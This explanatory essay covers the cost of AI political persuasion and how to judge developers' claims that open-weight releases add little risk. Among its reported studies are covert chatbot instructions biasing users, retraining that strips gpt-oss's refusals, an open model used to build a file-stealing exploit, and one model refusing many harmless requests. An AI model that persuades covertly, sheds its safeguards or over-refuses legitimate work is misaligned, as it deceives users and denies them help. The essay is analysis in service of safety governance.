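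The covert group represents the threat from a company that controls a popular chatbot. Such a company already has an audience, and changing the assistant's instructions would cost it almost nothing. If the 1-point estimate were correct and applied to ten million users, the effect would amount to 100,000 people. The main cost would be lost business. Participants in the covert group rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

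An outside group with no chatbot of its own first has to get voters to talk to one.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included the price of getting that attention. They first tested a chatbot against a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The researchers then estimated what each method would cost outside a survey:

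cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect on that person

For the video, they used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners put this at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. Viewers at home pay less attention than survey participants, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. That reduces the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000:

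$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

For the chatbot, they tried three ways of recruiting people and assumed that the whole 5-point effect would remain.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the rest of the money went to finding people and getting them to take part. The Meta figures count anyone who typed at least one statement. Counting only people who typed at least two raises the cost with the $1 offer from $53 to about $73.

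AI persuasion appears to cost half to three-quarters as much as advertising, but this depends on using different assumptions for the two methods. The next table applies other assumptions to the same prices.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Advertisement | Chatbot, through Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the advertisement, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $48 |
| 14% for the advertisement, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48 |
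| 14% for both | $7 | $341 |

The chatbot is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their survey effect, and the experts' median estimate was seven times that. A chatbot may well keep more of its effect than an advertisement does, since anyone who types a reply is paying some attention. But it is unlikely to keep all of it, and Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those on Prolific.

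Advertising prices are uncertain too. Prices in Google's data ranged from $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, which would reduce the $100 estimate to between $5 and $16. The estimate could also be too low, because the survey effect came from a three-minute video, and the short advertisements that campaigns normally buy might persuade fewer people.

Better models change the result less than these assumptions do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots from 2025 raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. The earlier experiments had found no clear difference between the two. If a chatbot's lasting effect also rose by half, the cost through Prolific would fall from $48 to $32. Replacing the 1% assumption with the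 experts' median lowers the cost of advertising from $100 to $7.

The 2026 comparison also varied both the persuader and the format, because the advocate's video was short and fixed while the chatbot conversations typically lasted seven turns. It shows that a conversation with AI can be more persuasive than an advertisement, but not that AI is more persuasive than a person having the same conversation.

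These costs are all for changing a view on one policy, and views of well-known candidates may be harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### How many people reply

Chatbot campaigns are also harder to expand than advertising. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so chatbot conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500. YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people in a month and, even under the 1% assumption, persuade 21,000. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) typed two or more statements to the chatbot.

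Real campaigns have had similar response rates. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and offered them an AI assistant to answer questions. Just over 10,000 replied, as Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*. A partner at Vector Political, which runs such assistants, told NPR that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

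About 99% of the people these campaigns texted therefore received only a fixed written message. A human usually writes and sends that first text, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. The AI provides no uplift over an ordinary text campaign for people who don't answer.

### From paid participants to real targets

Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion requires participants to see the message and doesn't examine whether they consider such outreach legitimate.

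Participants were paid whether they faced AI or human persuaders, so payment did not directly favour AI. But AI's lead came from long messages full of facts, which unpaid readers may not finish. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, has its bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. If their later replies are as short, the bots will resemble the restricted AI that only tied with the coached debaters.

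Persuasive effects also fade. In the 2025 tuition experiment, the increase in support fell from about 13 points to 5 in five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, between four and a half and ten months after most of the conversations. The effects of both AI and human persuaders had shrunk substantially, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. Fading reduces the harm from a campaign that starts early, but it gives little protection against someone who acts the day before a vote or needs only one payment from a victim.

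Suppose two rival parties can each use AI to move the vote three points in their own favour. If both do, the result is the same as if neither had. But a party that gave up AI while its opponent kept it would lose three points. The baseline for estimating AI's effect on the election is therefore a contest in which neither party uses it, whereas one party's gain from AI should be compared with a contest in which only its opponent does.

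In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford describes a pessimistic possibility in which this competition becomes an arms race to find, distort or invent facts. The voting result might not change, but voters could get worse information.

The two sides' effects may not cancel out if one side has a better model, or if AI companies decide which positions their models will argue for. A hidden campaign may meet no organised opposition because nobody else knows it is happening, and fraud victims often hear only from the fraudster.

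In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon concludes that AI is unlikely to change election results significantly in the near future, and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. The cost and response figures support the conclusion about elections for campaigns that have to find their own audience.

### Many conversations at once

The main reply to this scepticism is that a person can give full attention to only one conversation at a time, while AI can hold thousands at once. At 14 minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take a human team more than 2,300 hours. A campaign could hardly recruit and train enough people to do this in the final weekend before a vote, and no human team could hold the conversations as cheaply as AI.

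How much this is worth again depends on the cost of reaching people. Suppose a text message costs 3 cents and a human persuader earns $15 an hour. At the Wisconsin response rate, it takes about 110 texts, or $3.30, to start one conversation. The other figures below are based on the 5-cent model cost in the 2025 study and the shifts in the British experiments.

| | Ordinary person | AI |
|---|---|---|
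| Reaching someone who replies | $3.30 | $3.30 |
| Holding the conversation | $3.50 | $0.05 |
| Total | $6.80 | $3.35 |
| Average shift in opinion | 4.7 points | 13 points |
| Cost per point | $1.45 | $0.26 |

AI costs a seventieth as much as a human to hold the conversation, but the total cost falls only by half because AI and human persuaders need the same texts. Once AI's greater persuasiveness is included, shifting opinion by one point costs less than a fifth as much as it does with human persuaders. That is a substantial uplift, although the real gap may be smaller because one person can often handle several text conversations at once while waiting for voters to reply.

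But a team of paid persuaders may not be the cheapest alternative. If the experts' median estimate is right, a campaign can persuade a voter with advertisements for about $7, less than any of the chatbot estimates. The campaign would then gain nothing by switching from advertisements to AI, even though AI is much cheaper than human persuaders.

The advantage is greatest for someone who can reach people for free, such as a company with its own chatbot or an operator whose accounts already take part in online discussions. Without the $3.30, the comparison is between $3.50 and 5 cents. A fraudster who takes thousands of dollars from each victim can also justify a high cost of reaching people, and AI would let the fraudster keep many more conversations going.

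## Judging a claim that a new model adds little risk

An AI persuader may add little risk when used by a campaign that has to buy its audience, but a great deal when used by a company whose chatbot already has one. The claim that a new model "adds little risk" is incomplete until someone names the attacker and what the attacker would use without the model. Developers make this claim when they publish a model's weights, and some reserve the right to make it when a competitor's safeguards are weaker than their own.

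### Six parts of a complete analysis

Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 authors from 16 organisations, proposed a way to check claims about open-weight models in 2024. They adapted it from threat modelling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. A complete analysis has six parts:

1. Threat: the misuse in question, how attackers would carry it out, and what resources they have.
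2. Existing risk: how much of this harm people can already cause without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences: the technical and legal measures that already limit the harm.
4. Marginal risk: evidence of what open-weight models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ease of defence: how far new or improved measures could deal with the addition.
6. Uncertainty: the assumptions behind the analysis.

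Defences appear twice because existing protections may stop a new attack and defenders can also respond to it. Spam filters, for example, can catch a phishing email whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Most uplift experiments measure only what an attacker gains and leave out how defenders respond.

Kapoor and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean additional risk, which can be large even when older tools already allow the same misuse. They judged that open image models considerably increased the risk from sexual images altered without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with photo editors, and a bot using older machine learning had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open models added to the risk because non-experts could use versions tuned to depict a particular person, the models ran on an ordinary laptop, and users could easily get around any guardrails.

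Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about software that searches for security flaws, where they considered the marginal risk low. Potential attackers, from lone hackers to states, already had free tools for the job. Defenders could run similar tools on their own code, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that a single flaw did not expose everything. They could also use language models, and they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The group knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the search with open models. Closed models were not clearly safer, because the developer has to tell apart a security engineer and a criminal who may make the same request.

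That conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions are much less certain now. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to find a flaw in Firefox and build a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer. Although an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, a developer can't cite the 2024 finding as evidence about a 2026 model.

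### Gaps in earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The table shows which parts each study left out altogether.

| Misuse | Parts left out |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Existing risk, marginal risk, ease of defence, uncertainty |
| Cyberattacks | Existing risk, marginal risk, uncertainty |
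| Phishing emails aimed at particular people | Existing defences, marginal risk, uncertainty |
| Disinformation | Existing defences, marginal risk |
| Sexual images made without consent | Existing defences, uncertainty |
| Voice-cloning scams | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | None |

Four of the seven studies offered no evidence of marginal risk, which helps explain why researchers disagreed. The biology study showed that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and critics replied that the same information was on the internet. Both claims can be true, because the study's finding is about what a model can do and the critics' reply is about the baseline.

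Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but can't establish by itself that open models increase risk. The same standard applies to claims that a model adds little risk, since a lack of evidence of added risk may only mean that nobody has made the comparison.

Even a complete analysis of the added risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and the drawbacks of withholding the model, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of.

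### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The first question uses a fixed limit, while the second uses a post-AI baseline because it compares the model with other open models.

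In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to answer these questions by playing the part of a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing. The attacker could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it rarely refused. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

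| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrained model against OpenAI's closed model o3, biology | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests, behind on the rest |
| Retrained model against three open models, biology | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Original model without a browser against the same open models, biology | Another open model at or near its level on most tests |
| Original and retrained models against o3, cybersecurity | Below o3 on every test where the models' scores differed |

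OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas. In the hardest cyber tests, which simulated attacks on a network, every model including o3 scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This exaggerated how much the retrained gpt-oss added, which is the safer error when deciding on a release. Comparing the models without retraining is more even-handed, but it could miss differences in how easily attackers can improve each one. They list ease of retraining among the factors they did not measure.

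In cybersecurity, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3. It therefore didn't measure how much hacking ability gpt-oss added beyond existing open models, and the cybersecurity case for release depended on gpt-oss's low scores.

In biology, the researchers' baseline was a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They used it to represent what an attacker might get from the public version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If real attackers get less than that from the public version, the baseline is too strong and makes gpt-oss appear to add less risk than it does.

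No novices or other volunteers took part, so the study measured what the models could do, not uplift. Even a model's test score depends on how many attempts it gets. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching downloaded software in private might be able to make that many, but repeated attempts on a live system would risk discovery.

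The researchers also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open releases could reach the High or Critical threshold without any one of them making a large jump. Risk accumulates the same way in the five-release example.

### Open releases in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, made a similar case for its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it mainly asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and looked for worst-case abilities by retraining the model. It concluded that a material increase in risk was unlikely.

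The company also says that finding a model doesn't advance the dangerous-capability frontier is "important but not sufficient". A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still be easier to obtain or adapt, or can accept images and sound that they can't. Thinking Machines Lab considered these possibilities for Inkling, but OpenAI's comparison of test scores for gpt-oss did not cover them.

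Outsiders have less to check, however, because Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) publishes scores for reasoning, coding and refusals, but none for the biological, chemical and cyber capability tests. The general scores make the company's conclusion plausible. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, Inkling scored 54%, while the open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2 scored 59% and 62%. But Inkling could still be better than those models at biology.

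The refusal scores are weak evidence about the risk from determined attackers. Inkling scored much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of adversarial requests (78% against 36%), but OpenAI's experiment showed how completely retraining can remove refusals. Hardware may be a bigger obstacle, because even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. However, people can also pay other companies for access.

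A comparison with existing open models is reassuring only if one of them is about as capable as the new release. The risk added by GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, was harder to judge. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued in a September report that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open models, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants the United States to develop more of them, and both companies have money at stake.

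Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites UK AISI's July estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. A developer can't conclude from this gap alone that an open release adds nothing new, because attackers can't use every closed model freely. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Mythos Preview, and it can screen requests to its public models and close accounts. If these measures stop an attacker, the alternative to a new open model is an older open model.

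Soon after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert argued that fears about open models had been exaggerated. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, yet there was little public evidence of greater harm. Lambert also argued that even releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

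Even if an equally capable open model would soon have come out anyway, releasing a model earlier adds risk, equal to the extra harm people can do in the meantime. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, an open release in April would have given attackers those abilities about four months earlier. Those months could have been unusually dangerous because developers had not yet fixed most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

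A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for what was coming. Neither the quiet weeks after the release nor the October disclosures show how much risk GLM-5.3 added, because attackers need time to make use of a new model and people were also searching for flaws with other models.

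### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

A developer can change the safeguards on a closed model at any time. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. This could let those organisations reduce their safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

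Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. By May 2025 the condition was much broader. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to reduce it.

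The clause OpenAI added in April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the adjustment must "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can reduce risk less when a competitor's unprotected model is available.

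Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows lower security for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. The company argues that some measures protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is also a good argument for common rules, since a measure that achieves little at one company could achieve much more if every company had to adopt it.

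Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 in February 2026. The current version, 3.4 (2026), has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" and a section of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that these reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Readers can then see the total as well as Anthropic's contribution to it.

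OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues break the argument for weaker safeguards into three claims that a company would have to establish:

- The competitor's model has passed the capability threshold.
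- The competitor's model lacks equivalent safeguards.
- Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies have trouble judging the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A competitor's published scores may be incomplete or exaggerated, but an open-weight model is easier to assess because anyone can download and test it.

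Safeguards are harder to judge from outside. Competitors may keep some of them secret, and different techniques can give equal protection. A company that wants to save money or release sooner also has a motive to think its rivals careless. If it were 80% sure of each of the three claims, and its errors were independent, it would have only about a 51% chance of being right about all of them:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

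The third claim also requires a definition of a "meaningful" or "small" increase, which the frameworks don't provide. Williams and colleagues argue that even with two equally capable models, total misuse risk stays the same only under certain conditions.

| Condition | How it could fail | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the competitor's unprotected model | They use a better-known model instead | Questionable |
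| They can switch to it easily | It needs more computing power or technical skill | Questionable |
| They gain nothing from using both models | The two have different strengths | Unlikely to hold |

A hypothetical example shows how much these conditions matter. Of 100 attackers, 60 use a competitor's unprotected model and succeed 30% of the time. The other 40 have never heard of it or can't run it, and succeed 10% of the time without AI. That makes 22 successes. If a second company then removes the safeguards from an equally capable but much better-known model, all 100 attackers can succeed 30% of the time, which makes 30 successes. If using both models together raises the rate to 35%, there will be 35. Removing the safeguards therefore increases the number of successful attacks by more than a third, or by well over half if attackers combine the models, even though the second model is no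 more capable than the first.

Accidents are different again because a chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms its own users. A second careless company therefore adds more victims, even if the first company's chatbot is just as bad.

Comparing safeguards with a competitor's can also start a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but it could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than that developer's and still keep the promise. Other companies could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower their own.

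### Other people's recklessness as an excuse

Krueger, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *The Real AI*, objects to this whole way of reasoning. If one laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, a second laboratory is not entitled to run the same risk. People don't normally accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for endangering lives. Krueger adds that companies should be cooperating to avoid building dangerous systems, and that treating each company's contribution separately makes it normal not to cooperate.

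The laboratory example is a weaker objection to marginal analysis than it looks. Two such laboratories would together carry a 1.99% risk a month, so the second nearly doubles the risk and would be unacceptable under marginal analysis too. Biosafety specialists do sometimes use marginal reasoning. Williams and colleagues note that these specialists may see relatively little added risk in one more laboratory working with a virus that several already hold, though they work under strict regulation that AI companies don't face.

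The objection is much stronger when any one of several developers could cause the same catastrophe. In a hypothetical case, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines what happens, and its system has only a 10% chance of being safe.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
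|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Each of three developers could correctly say that dropping out would lower the risk by only 2.9 points, about a thirtieth of the total. But their three contributions add up to less than nine of the 89 points. Most of the risk would not appear in any developer's marginal estimate, because it would disappear only if all three stopped.

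Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

One main defense of marginal analysis is that absolute risk is much harder to measure. Critics can answer that a developer who cannot show that the total risk is acceptable should not add to it, but showing this would require much stronger evidence than companies now produce.

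The other reply is that safeguards have drawbacks, such as refusals that can get in the way of legitimate work, and these are hard to justify if attackers can use another model. In the comparison published with Inkling, Claude Fable 5 scored highest on a benchmark's harmful requests, at 96%, but only 55% on its harmless ones, where every other model scored at least 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% and 98%, so stronger protection does not always interfere this much with harmless requests. Weakening safeguards has drawbacks too, including lost public trust and possible legal liability if a company relaxes its protections after recognising a danger.

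These replies support using marginal risk to decide whether a particular safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but they don't show that the total risk is acceptable. Anthropic in effect conceded this in its 2025 clause, which would have let the company lower its safeguards while asking the government to deal with the total risk.

### Questions to ask about the claim

- Which misuse and which attackers does the claim cover? Kapoor and colleagues point out that people often treat "cybersecurity risk" as one threat, although finding flaws and writing malicious software need separate analyses.
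- Has anyone measured what the model adds, and which assumptions would make the result out of date? Kapoor and colleagues ask for both.
- How would defenders respond? Kapoor and colleagues include new defences as well as existing ones.
- Did the developer retrain the comparison models as thoroughly as its own? Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do so and disclosed it.
- Is the model easier to run, adapt or use than others of equal ability? Thinking Machines Lab considered this separately from test scores.
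- Can outsiders see the results for the dangerous capabilities in question? The Inkling model card gives only a conclusion.
- How much sooner would attackers get these abilities because of the release? Lambert's distinction between an acceleration and a sudden jump makes this worth estimating.
- Do the attackers know about the alternative model, can they switch to it, and would they gain from using both? Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can assume favourable answers.
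- How did the company establish that a competitor's safeguards are weaker? OpenAI's clause commits it to sharing information that supports such a claim.
- What will the total risk be after the release, and who has judged it acceptable? Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk, and Krueger's objection applies whenever nobody has done so.
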